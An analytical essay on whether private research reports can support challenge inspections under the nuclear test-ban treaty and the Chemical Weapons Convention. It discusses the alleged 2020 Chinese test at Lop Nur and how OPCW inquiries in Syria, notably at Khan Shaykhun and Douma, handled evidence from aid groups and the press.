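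If the asking government then goes to the Council, an expert group could examine the private report directly, since its task covers all available information. In return, the accused state might ask who funds the group that wrote the report and how it obtained the shipping records, much as Russia asked about Pevchikh.

In the tunnel example, if the test-ban treaty were in force, a government could question the accused state directly. It could also ask the treaty's data centre for an expert analysis of station recordings from the day of the alleged explosion and any other relevant data the government supplies. The group's images and any private seismic recordings might then reach the centre's analysts through an official channel. If the accused state answers that the tunnel is a mine, the asking government would have to decide whether the station data justify going further.

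The group's position is much weaker if no government adopts the report. The group cannot trigger either deadline itself, and a secretariat that receives its letter has no duty to question the accused state. One willing government would be enough, and it need not be a neighbour or a great power. But governments may stay silent to protect trade or an alliance, or to avoid a public quarrel like the one over Navalny. Under the chemical convention, the accused state could still ask the Council to help clear its name, and might do so if the publicity were hurting its exports. The test-ban treaty has no equivalent provision.

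## What a request for an on-site inspection must rest on

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a government may request an on-site inspection only on listed kinds of evidence, which do not include private reports. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such list, so a government may rely on a private report if it is willing to make the request in its own name. No state has used either right, although parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to do so since 1997.

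### The test-ban treaty's closed list

Article IV, paragraph 37 of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires a state to base its request on information collected by the treaty's International Monitoring System, on "relevant technical information obtained by national technical means of verification", or on both. The state must have obtained the national information in line with generally recognised principles of international law. The paragraph does not provide for any other kind of evidence.

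The monitoring system consists of stations that record seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. As of February, 307 of the 337 planned facilities were certified (CTBTO, 2026). Every party would receive the data, but the negotiators left states to judge whether a signal came from a nuclear test, as *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban* explains on behalf of the CTBTO's legal office (Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues, 2013). This leaves some room for private analysts, because paragraph 37 restricts who may collect the information but not who may interpret it. A government could base its request on the system's recordings and rely on a university seismologist to explain them.

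The treaty does not define national technical means. The US government analysis hosted by FAS interprets the term broadly, to include nationally owned stations of the same types as the treaty's own, reconnaissance satellites, ships, aircraft, and ground stations with other kinds of sensor. This list is expressly not exhaustive. Paragraph 5 protects the use of such means if it is consistent with principles of international law, "including that of respect for the sovereignty of States". States that disliked the use of such means had proposed the wording on sovereignty. According to the US analysis, this wording adds no separate requirement, because international law already requires respect for sovereignty. This is one government's interpretation and does not bind other parties.

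A request must also give the estimated place and time of the event, its probable environment, the boundaries of the area to be inspected, and all the data on which the request is based. The director-general must send the request to every party within 24 hours. A government whose best evidence comes from a secret satellite would therefore have to disclose some of that evidence to its rivals or make its request without it. Published evidence can be shared without revealing secrets, but it may not qualify as a basis for a request.

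The list restricts only the basis of the request. Under paragraph 44, the director-general must give the Executive Council any additional information that a State Party provides about the event before the Council votes. He must also pass on anything else the secretariat has that he thinks relevant or that the Council asks for. A government could use this provision to put a private report before the Council, as long as the request itself rests on a source on the list.

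### The dispute over spying

The treaty's negotiators, who met in Geneva from 1994 to 1996, did not agree on what counted as national technical means. *The Treaty Provisions*, the Acronym Institute's history of the talks, reports that some delegations meant only satellites and monitoring stations outside the treaty's network, while others included intercepted communications and other military intelligence. The most contested sources were human ones, such as spies, leaks and whistleblowers, which Russia and others wanted to exclude.

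China and Pakistan opposed all national means. They argued that only a few states had such technology, and that a treaty that accepted national means might make espionage respectable. Pakistan's foreign minister warned of information that was "subjective, selective and unreliable". In 1995 the G-21, a group of non-aligned states, also wanted decisions on inspections to be based on the monitoring system. But most of its members cared more about preventing abuse than banning national means altogether, and Pakistan accepted that an accused state could use its own to defend itself.

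Several governments proposed compromises. Iran's draft treaty would have required a request to be based on monitoring-system data, with other information only as a supplement. Australia's would have allowed requests based on "any relevant supplementary data or information". France proposed accepting both monitoring data and information from national means but giving them different weight, and South Africa wanted the new organisation to evaluate the national information objectively. The United States rejected these compromises and called the issue a "treaty breaker". According to the Acronym Institute, the Clinton administration feared that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would tell the Senate the treaty was unverifiable if they could not use their own sources.

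Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman of the talks, largely gave the United States what it wanted. His text allowed information from national technical means but required it to be technical and lawfully obtained. Russia understood the requirement of lawfulness to exclude espionage. On 14 August 1996 Ramaker added an assurance that any request must rest on objective information and that the treaty would respect states' sovereignty. China accepted this and turned to the voting rules.

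The compromise did not settle how much spying is lawful. States have long tolerated satellites that photograph them from orbit, but a sensor secretly planted on another state's territory would probably violate its sovereignty. Private researchers may also be accused of spying. Valerio and McCarthy (2026), in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months*, report that Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground tests, has been in Chinese detention since November 2024 on spying charges, according to his supporters and a US senator. If a government relied on data from a researcher in this position, the accused state would probably call the data stolen. But paragraph 37 refers to international law, so breaking one country's secrecy laws would not necessarily disqualify the data.

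### Whether a government can adopt private analysis

If a private group publishes a satellite study of a test site and a foreign ministry endorses it, the ministry might argue that the study is now information from national technical means. The American reading would support this argument, because its open-ended list does not rule out bought information. Governments regularly buy satellite images, and a ministry that does so is collecting information for the state. The purpose of the rule may also favour the ministry. China and Pakistan complained that only a few states could obtain or check intelligence, but almost any government, including the accused, can buy a commercial image. A government that adopts a study can also be held responsible for it, because the treaty's penalties for abusive requests would fall on that government.

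The drafting history suggests that a state's endorsement does not turn a private study into national technical means. Australia's wording would have covered a private study, but the negotiators settled on something narrower. They also chose not to copy the much more open rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they had available. If endorsement were enough, a ministry could turn a newspaper article or an anonymous leak into national technical means by putting it on official paper, and the list would exclude almost nothing. Paragraph 6 also forbids states to interfere with national technical means, so if private studies counted, an accused state might have to tolerate a private group's sensors as it must tolerate a government's. No delegation seems to have proposed that.

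Whether a government can base an inspection request on a private group's study probably depends on what it does with the study. If its own analysts buy the images, check them and reach the same conclusion, the government has obtained technical information itself, and the group has only told it where to look. If the ministry just forwards the group's conclusion, the objection that it obtained nothing by national means is hard to answer. Shipping records and interviews would not qualify in either case, because they are not technical information in any ordinary sense.

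Seismic evidence is easier to fit into the list. A private scientist who reanalyses the monitoring system's recordings is working with information that the system collected. It is less clear whether recordings from a university's own seismometer qualify, although its government could ask the secretariat to certify the station as a "cooperating national facility", with the Council's agreement and at the government's expense. If a party asked, the treaty's data centre could then draw on the station's recordings when the Council considers an inspection request. But such stations remain formally outside the monitoring system. The Acronym Institute thought it unclear whether governments could use the same arrangement to supply commercial satellite images.

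The treaty does not clearly assign anyone to rule on these arguments. The director-general must check that a request contains the required details, including the data behind it, but has no express power to reject data as the wrong kind. States may refer a dispute about interpretation to the International Court of Justice only by mutual consent, and the Council must vote within four days. In practice, Council members would settle the matter by deciding whether the evidence convinced them.

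### The chemical convention's open wording

Under Article IX, paragraph 9, of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a request for a challenge inspection must include "all appropriate information on the basis of which a concern has arisen". Part X of the convention's Verification Annex repeats this requirement in substance and lists what else a request must contain. The requesting state must name the state to be inspected, give the site's size and type, identify the provisions it thinks that state has broken, and describe the nature and circumstances of the suspected breach. It may add any other information it considers necessary.

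The rule requires a government to disclose the information that prompted its concern but does not restrict the source of that information. A government may therefore attach a private report, credit its authors and offer no other evidence. An accused state could argue that an anonymous or purchased allegation is not "appropriate". But the Council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope, and a request based on a weak source is not necessarily any of these.

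What each treaty bans may explain part of the difference. A nuclear explosion usually produces signals that distant instruments can record, so negotiators could expect the evidence to come from instruments. A nerve agent factory may produce no such signal, and the first sign of it could be an odd purchase, a former employee's account or a photograph. A list of permitted evidence modelled on the test-ban treaty's would exclude much of what a government is likely to have.

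### Votes, deadlines and penalties

The treaties also differ in what happens once a state has made its request:

| | Test-ban treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Council vote | At least 30 of 51 members must approve | The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all 41 members vote to stop it |
| Time for the vote | 96 hours | 12 hours |
| Notice to the accused state | The director-general forwards the request within 6 hours | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the point of entry |
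| Start of the inspection | Inspectors arrive within 6 days of the request and begin within 72 hours of arrival | The state must give access within 108 hours of their arrival |
| Length | Up to 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 | Up to 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more |
| Penalties for abuse | Paying for the preparations, or temporary loss of the right to request inspections or sit on the Council | Paying some or all of the inspection's costs |

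Diplomats call the test-ban procedure a "green light" because the Council must approve an inspection, and the chemical one a "red light" because an inspection goes ahead unless the Council blocks it. A test-ban request fails if 22 members vote against it, abstain or stay away, whereas a chemical request survives if 11 members do not vote to block it. A government with imperfect evidence and moderate support on the Council would probably fail under the test-ban rule and succeed under the chemical one.

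The United States wanted inspections under the test-ban treaty to go ahead unless the Executive Council voted to stop them, because some traces of an explosion disappear quickly. China wanted each inspection to need approval by a two-thirds majority, while Ramaker's drafts required a simple majority. In August 1996, after Chinese diplomats told the Americans that China could not otherwise sign, the two sides settled on 30 votes in favour, roughly three fifths of the Council. Australia and France had proposed linking the voting rule to the evidence. In Australia's version, an inspection based on data from the treaty's monitoring system would have gone ahead unless two thirds of the Council objected, while one based only on national means would have needed two thirds in favour. The final treaty requires 30 votes whatever the evidence, although members may well find shared data more persuasive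 than one government's satellite pictures.

Once the Council has approved an inspection, the inspectors report after 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of the Council votes to end it. A majority of the Council must separately approve any drilling for radioactive samples.

Both treaties penalize only abusive requests, so a government that had honest grounds for its request should not be penalized if inspectors find nothing. Under the test-ban treaty, penalties can follow only if the Council has rejected the request, or ended the inspection, because it considered the request frivolous or abusive. This should protect a government that relied in good faith on a private study that later proved mistaken, though its defence would be weaker if it had not tried to check the study.

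### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

Syria seemed the most likely place for the first challenge inspection. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under pressure after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared its arsenal, but inspectors soon suspected that the declaration was incomplete. Commentators then proposed that a government name a suspected site and demand access. The Executive Council was unlikely to block such an inspection. Blocking one requires the votes of 31 of its 41 members, and in November 2016 only four voted against a decision condemning Syria and ordering further inspections.

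Governments did not request a challenge inspection in Syria partly because they had other ways to get inspectors into the same places. The Council's September 2013 decision on destroying Syria's weapons already required inspectors to visit any site that a State Party identified as part of the programme, unless the director-general thought the visit unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. The 2016 decision added regular inspections at two research centres. The secretariat was also investigating alleged attacks and questioning Syrian officials about gaps in their declaration. A challenge inspection would have added little authority to these measures and increased the confrontation with Syria. At first, governments also still needed Syria's help to remove the weapons it had declared.

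The war added practical risks, because inspectors depended on the Syrian government for their safety on many journeys, and it could delay them by declaring a road unsafe. Even in peacetime, a state can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive, which may be long enough to remove documents or small equipment. If inspectors then found nothing, the accused government could present the result as proof of innocence, and the next request would be harder to justify.

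Other countries have the same reasons not to request an inspection. A government may prefer to correct a rival's declaration quietly, may not want to reveal how it learned of a site, and may worry that the rival will respond with a request of its own. Tabassi and colleagues expect test-ban inspections to be very rare too. The lack of requests does not show that private evidence is inadequate, because governments have not used their secret intelligence to request inspections either. An outside group may need a sympathetic government willing to be the first to request an inspection, which is harder to find than one willing to ask a question.

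### The accusation against China

The test-ban inspection procedure was meant to resolve accusations like the American claim that China carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary of state for arms control, made the claim on 6 February at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that he also said China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The method he described, called decoupling, means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic waves. The US delegation had the speech recorded as an official conference document, but this did not oblige China to respond.

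Zhou (2026) reported in *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* that China rejected the charge and accused the United States of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. China's foreign ministry spokesman called the charge "completely groundless".

On the day of the speech, Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, said that the monitoring system had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test. On 17 February the US official Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles away, had recorded the magnitude 2.75 signal, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff report in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* that the station was a primary station of the monitoring system. Floyd then confirmed that the system had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds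 apart, at 9:18 a.m. Universal Time. Both were far below its threshold of about 500 tonnes. His two statements are compatible, because the network can record a tremor without being able to identify it.

Yeaw thought there was very little chance that the signal was anything but "a singular explosion". Ben Dando, who leads seismology at NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors for nuclear tests, told NPR that the wave pattern was consistent with an explosion, but that one weak signal from a single station could also have had a natural cause. He estimated that a nuclear test would have had a yield of perhaps tens of tonnes, or perhaps hundreds of tonnes or even a kilotonne if it was conducted in a cavity.

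Private researchers could not determine whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compared commercial images from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change in the northern tunnel area of the test site, but acknowledged that China might have used another part of the site, or that a test in the tunnels might have left nothing visible from above. They found no seismic event at the site in public databases, only a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away.

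In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, the seismologist Kitov (2026) searched three days of the monitoring system's recordings by comparing new signals with those of known events nearby, a method that can reveal tremors too weak for the standard procedure. The search produced 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during the working day, which suggested mining and other industry. Analysts had not reviewed the events, and Kitov did not identify a nuclear test.

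If the treaty had been in force in June 2020, a government could have used these items in different ways:

| Item | Could it support a request? |
|---|---|
| The signal recorded in Kazakhstan and the two events Floyd described | Yes, because the monitoring system collected the data |
| Undisclosed US intelligence, if any exists | Yes, if it is technical and lawfully obtained, but the request would have to include it |
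| The recordings Kitov reanalysed | Yes, in principle, although his results do not point to a test |
| The images Rodgers and Bermudez studied | Perhaps, if a government bought and analysed them itself, but they showed no change |
| Dando's assessment, official speeches and press reports | Not as a basis, but a State Party could submit them to the Council |
| China's denial | No, but the Council would receive it before voting |

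The United States could therefore have met the test in paragraph 37 without any secret evidence. Floyd's cautious reading would not have prevented this, because a request can rest on data whose cause is uncertain, and an inspection is meant to resolve that uncertainty. It is less clear that it could have found 30 votes. When PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) appeared on 17 February, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation. A former senior official told CNN that information about the test had been declassified, but Yeaw would not tell reporters whether the United States had anything beyond the seismic readings.

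The location would have been another difficulty. Floyd's coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart. The treaty's protocol limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres in any direction, and no state has to accept two inspections at once. So the requesting government would have had to choose one location, or argue from other evidence that the true site lay elsewhere. Images of a tunnel could have been very useful at this stage, even if they could not justify the request.

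An inspection requested in 2026 would also have come too late for some of the best evidence. Aftershocks and radioactive noble gases such as xenon and argon fade within days or months, although drilling might still recover longer-lived material. Even a successful inspection might not have settled the dispute, because the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion and governments could disagree about whether a test with a tiny yield counts as one.

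On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear explosion. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that similar American experiments between 2021 and 2023 might explain why officials became more confident about the 2020 event. Such research could strengthen a future request based on national technical means, but other governments would need to see enough of the results to judge them.

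According to Tabassi and colleagues, states may not even use the monitoring system's data for verification until the treaty enters into force. The American accusation is in tension with that rule, because its main public evidence was a signal from one of the system's stations.

### The tunnel and the factory

In the tunnel example, a government could not request a test-ban inspection on the research group's report alone. It would first search the monitoring system's recordings for a signal from near the tunnel. Even a weak signal would give it a proper basis for the request, and it could then submit the images and shipping records to the Council as additional information.

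Without a signal, the government would need evidence from its own sensors or satellites, or would have to argue that images it had bought and analysed itself were national technical means. That argument might succeed, but the request must also state when the explosion happened. Images taken over 14 months can show that workers dug a tunnel and later sealed it, but they would date an explosion only to within weeks or months. The Council could also object that the images showed only preparations, since the sole purpose of an inspection is to find out whether an explosion has already occurred.

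The building beside the fertiliser works is a much easier case under the chemical convention. A State Party could attach the group's report, with its images and shipping records, and explain why the ventilation and corrosion-resistant pumps suggest a nerve agent factory. The accused state's allies would need 31 votes within 12 hours to stop the inspection, and dated images that anyone can check would make it hard to call the request frivolous. The requesting government should still test the evidence first, because if inspectors found that the building was a warehouse, it would be embarrassed and might face a claim that it should pay for the inspection.

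Both treaties allow the requesting state to send an observer with the inspectors, if the accused state agrees. The observer must represent the requesting state and be a national of that state or of another party to the treaty, but does not have to be an official. A government could therefore nominate one of the analysts who wrote the report. If the accused state refused, the inspectors would record the refusal in their own report.

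## Evidence from aid groups and the press in chemical weapons investigations

No government has requested a challenge inspection, but OPCW inspectors have been investigating reported chemical attacks in Syria since 2014. They often reached the site of an attack late or not at all, so they used testimony from witnesses whom aid groups had found, soil that rescue workers had collected, hospital records and video. The groups had no right to take part in the investigations, but the rules let inspectors use information from any source. How much inspectors trusted this material depended mostly on whether they could trace and test it.

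### The legal basis of each inquiry

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out its procedure for alleged attacks in Part XI of its Verification Annex, *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*. A State Party starts an investigation, either through Article IX or by asking for help under Article X if it believes chemical weapons have been used against it. Inspectors may go to any area the alleged attack could have affected, and to hospitals and refugee camps, after consulting the host state. They may take the samples they consider necessary, interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff, and attend autopsies.

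Before the inspection team leaves, the director-general briefs it on additional information from the requesting state "or any other sources", so a rescue group's video could help inspectors plan their work. The final report must include anything the team learns that might identify the origin of the weapons.

Bertha (2021) found in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* that no state had ever requested an investigation under Part XI. Governments and international officials had instead created separate inquiries for Syria.

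The main investigative body is the Fact-Finding Mission, which began work in 2014. In its report on the attack at Khan Shaykhun, the OPCW (2017) gave the mission's legal basis as the director-general's general authority to uphold the convention's purpose, together with terms of reference that he and the Syrian government agreed by letter in May 2014. The Executive Council endorsed the mission in 2015. The Executive Council's decisions and a Security Council resolution require inspectors to study all available information about alleged attacks, whether from Syria or from others. This wording covers private material. But the mission may establish only whether someone used a chemical weapon, not who did so.

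From 2015, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism was charged with determining who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. According to its *OPCW UN JIM 7th Report* (2018), the Security Council mandated it to identify, as far as feasible, those involved in attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed. Russia vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate in late 2017. By then, according to Hart in *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*, both the Security Council and the OPCW's Executive Council were deadlocked over whether the Syrian government was responsible.

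The United Kingdom and its supporters took the matter to a special session of all the convention's parties in June 2018. Three non-governmental organisations addressed the session, according to the OPCW, but only governments submitted proposals and voted. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, records that the British draft passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The decision required the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, and the secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team to do so. The team may examine a case only if the Fact-Finding Mission found that chemical weapons use was at least likely and the joint mechanism had not reported on it. Its mandate therefore covered Douma but not Khan Shaykhun.

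| Inquiry | How a case begins | May it say who was responsible? | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part XI investigation | A State Party makes a request | It must report information on the weapons' origin | The annex does not set one |
| Fact-Finding Mission | The director-general sends a team | No | None named for Khan Shaykhun; "reasonable grounds" for Douma |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism (2015–2017) | The Fact-Finding Mission finds use or likely use | Yes | "Sufficient information", in the 2018 decision's summary of its findings on the 2014 and 2015 attacks |
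| Investigation and Identification Team | The same, if the joint mechanism did not report on the case | Yes | "Reasonable grounds" |

Russia and Syria argued that the 2018 decision was unlawful because only the Security Council could assign responsibility. Supporters' best textual argument is the clause in Part XI on the origin of weapons, which the decision cites. The clause shows that the drafters did not regard the question of origin as outside the secretariat's work. Opponents can reply that it applies only to Part XI investigations, and that knowing where a weapon came from is not the same as knowing who used it. But the conference of the parties can also take decisions on any matter within the convention's scope, so the argument for the team's legality is reasonably strong.

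### How private material reached the inspectors

Private information was usually used at the very beginning, when the secretariat's Information Cell, which monitors the media, searched news reports, blogs and aid groups' websites to judge whether an allegation was credible. After an attack in Saraqib in February 2018, the mission assessed the allegation using open sources and information from several non-governmental organisations, according to the OPCW (2018). A private report could thus help start an official inquiry without any government adopting it, which would be impossible under Part XI.

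Aid groups also put inspectors in touch with witnesses. Four Syrian organisations did so for the mission's investigation of Khan Shaykhun: the Syrian Civil Defence (a rescue service better known as the White Helmets), the Syrian American Medical Society, the Syrian Institute for Justice, and the Chemical Violations Documentation Centre. Some of them also helped with transport. The inspectors chose whom to interview, seeking a range of ages and roles, but they could choose only among people they knew about. A group that supports one side in a war might leave out a witness who contradicts its account, even without meaning to mislead.

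Rescuers and doctors also gave inspectors samples. Inspectors could not visit Ltamenah soon after the attacks there in March 2017, so the OPCW (2017) relied on interviews with casualties and medical staff and on environmental samples that others had brought out. Witnesses also gave inspectors photographs, videos and hospital files on memory cards.

### Chain of custody

A chain of custody is a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence, from collection to the laboratory. If the record has a gap, someone might have swapped the sample, contaminated it or taken it from somewhere else.

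The mission could guarantee the chain of custody only after it received a sample. Inspectors then photographed and sealed each item and kept it in their possession until it reached the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands. Staff there divided most samples and sent them to two independent, OPCW-approved laboratories. For the period before the handover, inspectors asked for photographs, video and testimony from the people who had collected the material. They acknowledged that this evidence could not fully verify the chain, though it gave a good degree of confidence in most cases.

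In the Khan Shaykhun inquiry, the mission dealt with the problem by grading its evidence:

| Grade | Material |
|---|---|
| Primary | First-hand testimony from interviewees; blood and other biomedical samples that inspectors saw someone take and then kept in their custody |
| Secondary | Samples that witnesses had collected, if testimony and documents or pictures supported them; documents, photographs and recordings from interviewees |
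| Tertiary | Samples with too little support; uncorroborated testimony; open-source information; information from States Parties |

The grades did not depend on whether a source was official, so a bag of soil from a rescue worker, with photographs of the digging, ranked above an unsupported statement from a government. But giving first-hand testimony the top grade was generous, because witnesses can be wrong and a partisan group may have found them. The mission tried to compensate by comparing accounts with each other and with laboratory results.

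### Khan Shaykhun

On 4 April 2017 many people in Khan Shaykhun, a town in north-western Syria outside the government's control, suddenly fell ill, and about 100 died. Two inspectors left The Hague the next morning and that night attended the autopsies of three victims who had died in neighbouring Turkey. On 8 April inspectors visited three Turkish hospitals and watched staff take blood from ten patients.

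By 22 June the mission had interviewed 34 people and received 30 environmental and 48 biomedical samples. Interviewees had also given it 415 photographs and 178 videos, and the mission held 699 pages of records. The White Helmets had supplied soil from a crater in the road, two dead birds and hair from a dead goat. One of the people who collected these samples explained each item to the inspectors and gave an interview a few days later. Both approved laboratories found sarin, a nerve agent, in the soil from the crater.

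The inspectors used DNA analysis to check blood samples that they had not seen anyone take. The health authority in opposition-held Idlib had supplied blood from seven people, and the Syrian American Medical Society had supplied blood from another seven. In each set, one name matched a person whose blood the inspectors had taken, or could take, themselves. The analysis showed that the two samples in each pair came from the same person, and all four samples tested positive for sarin or a similar substance. The mission then accepted the health authority's other six results and the medical society's other three positive results, but did not count the society's three inconclusive ones.

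This is decent evidence that the two organisations had labelled their samples honestly, but it rests on one match in each set, so it cannot rule out tampering with other vials. The main finding did not depend on the organisations' samples. The mission confirmed exposure in 20 people, and its own staff had witnessed the collection of positive samples from 11 of them, including the three who died. The private samples added nine people and made it harder to dismiss the others as isolated cases.

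The Syrian government also gave the mission soil and metal fragments that it said an unnamed volunteer had collected in the town. Its laboratory and the OPCW's both found sarin in soil from the crater. The Century Foundation, an American research institute, argued that these matching results from both sides helped to dispel doubts about custody. They also made it unlikely that the rescuers had made up the sarin findings. The results could not rule out that someone had contaminated the crater before either side took samples, but the evidence from patients' blood did not depend on the crater.

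The mission concluded that someone had used sarin as a weapon. It did not specify a general standard of proof in its report, although it expressed "utmost confidence" about the exposure of the best-documented patients. The mission could not establish how the sarin had reached the town. In October 2017 the joint mechanism concluded that the Syrian government was responsible.

Russia attacked the inquiry's impartiality. Truthdig's *Syria’s Alleged Sarin-Gas Attack*, an opinion piece critical of the investigation, recounts Russia's complaints that both team leaders were British and that nobody had inspected the town or the airbase from which the attack allegedly came. The team leaders' nationality does not explain why the Syrian government's own samples contained sarin. The lack of a visit is a better objection. The OPCW replied that a visit would have been dangerous, that the site had lost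 value as evidence over time, and that nobody disputed the use of sarin. This reply is good on whether an attack occurred but much weaker on who carried it out, because examining the crater and fragments in place could have helped show whether a bomb had fallen from an aircraft.

The mission also heard from two witnesses the Syrian government had presented. One described an explosion and a cloud above a building that he called a chemical warehouse. Inspectors included these accounts but said they could not corroborate them because they had been unable to interview more such witnesses. The ability to produce witnesses can therefore affect which account an inquiry finds better supported.

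### Douma

On 7 April 2018, reports spread on social media that a chemical attack in Douma, near Damascus, had killed dozens of people. The Information Cell rated the allegation highly credible after searching open sources, and the director-general began an on-site investigation on that basis. Syria also asked for a visit. By the time inspectors arrived, the government and its Russian allies controlled Douma. Shooting and a grenade explosion during a security check delayed the inspectors, who first entered the town on 21 April, two weeks after the attack.

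This time inspectors could collect much of the evidence themselves. The OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident of Alleged Use* (2019) lists 129 samples, 44 of which laboratories analysed in two rounds. Inspectors examined two yellow gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace and the other on a bed below a hole in a ceiling. They interviewed 39 witnesses, 13 of them in Damascus. The laboratories found no trace of nerve agents, but samples of wood, concrete and other materials from near the cylinders contained chlorinated compounds that do not occur naturally.

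In March 2019 the mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was probably chlorine gas. It defined reasonable grounds as a reliable body of evidence, consistent with other information, tending to show that an event had happened. This standard is well below proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a criminal conviction usually requires. It suits a body that reports facts to governments, but a finding that meets it is not certain.

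Private material mattered less to the chemical finding than it had at Khan Shaykhun, but more to the account of the deaths. Witnesses reported 43 deaths. The victims were buried before inspectors could examine the bodies, and the mission never exhumed them. It therefore relied on testimony, photographs and video for the victims' positions and symptoms, and could not link those symptoms to a specific chemical.

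The mission could treat a video as evidence if a witness handed over the original, but as background material if inspectors found it online. Inspectors used material from the internet mainly for planning and comparison, and wrote that their conclusion did not rely on open sources. The open sources they listed included tweets by the White Helmets and an article by Bellingcat. Witnesses and medical staff also gave inspectors videos, and the mission acknowledged that many of these were also online. It analysed the witnesses' copies if they still contained metadata, which can show when someone recorded a file.

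This distinction is sensible, because an original file and the person who supplied it are easier to check than an anonymous upload. It also means the mission was less independent of open sources than it sounds. Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019) later compared the official findings with the group's own evidence, and noted that the mission had established only that an attack took place.

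### The objections of Syria and Russia

Syria and Russia sent the OPCW detailed criticisms of the Douma report, and the OPCW (2019) published its replies that May. Syria asked how the mission could trust blood samples without a full chain of custody. The secretariat answered that inspectors had collected four of the eleven plasma samples and received the other seven from witnesses. For those seven, they had considered how many steps there were between collection and handover. None of the plasma samples contained nerve agent, so the chlorine finding did not depend on them.

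Syria also complained that inspectors had interviewed 26 witnesses outside the country and that it could not check their connection to the attack. The secretariat replied that the Executive Council's decisions let it gather evidence anywhere, and that it had to protect witnesses' identities. Both points are fair. A doctor with relatives in Damascus, for example, would have had good reason to fear exposure. But an accused state can hardly challenge a witness whose name it does not know, and the dispute over secret intelligence at the IAEA raises a similar problem.

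Syria argued that someone must have carried the cylinder into the bedroom, because a fall through the ceiling would have destroyed the bed. The mission had commissioned three independent analyses from experts in different countries, who found that the shape of the hole and the damage to the cylinder were consistent with a fall, and that the cylinder could have moved onto the bed at low speed after hitting the floor.

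Russia said the report had failed to disclose that staff divided the samples in the Netherlands and not in Syria. This was wrong, because the report described the division of samples at the OPCW's laboratory in the presence of a Syrian representative. Russia also complained that Syria received its share only after six months and under pressure. This complaint is more serious, because a state needs its share promptly to test the samples independently.

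Private critics made related points. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* objected that the mission had interviewed new witnesses in October 2018, six months after the first round, without explaining how it had found them. It also objected that the report merged all the testimony into one account and considered no competing explanation. The last objection is overstated, because the mission did consider other chemical sources, such as household bleach. The criticism of how the report handled testimony is partly justified. The report mentioned medical staff who saw no signs of a chemical attack and others who described foaming at the mouth and a strong odour, but it did little to explain why the mission found one group more convincing.

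### The former inspectors' dissent

In May 2019 someone leaked an internal engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had worked on the Douma case. He thought the two cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. A second former inspector had complained in 2018 that managers were removing doubts from a draft of the interim report. He argued that the levels of chlorinated compounds were too low to support a firm conclusion. WikiLeaks published emails and drafts from the dispute later in 2019.

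In February 2020, an OPCW-commissioned inquiry into the leaks found that both men had broken confidentiality rules. Fernando Arias, the director-general, stood by the report. He said that neither man had seen all the evidence and that much of the analysis had taken place after they stopped working on the case.

That reply explains why the mission could reasonably have reached a different conclusion, but it does not show that Henderson's engineering was wrong. The inquiry concerned a breach of confidentiality, so it could not settle the engineering disagreement over the hole in the concrete roof. The three outside analyses address his assessment more directly. The organisation could have reduced suspicion by publishing the dissent alongside those analyses and explaining where the calculations differed.

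The leak also turned an internal OPCW document into non-state information. Russia, which had often criticised others for relying on unofficial sources, used the document at the United Nations to attack the official finding. No rule prevented Russia from doing this, or Western governments from citing the White Helmets earlier.

### From finding an attack to naming the attacker

The Investigation and Identification Team published its first report, on the three attacks at Ltamenah, in April 2020. The team concluded that a Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on the hospital on 25 March 2017, affecting at least 30 people, and that a Syrian Su-22 aircraft dropped a sarin bomb on 30 March, affecting at least 60 (quoted in Al-Bab, 2020, a website on Middle Eastern politics).

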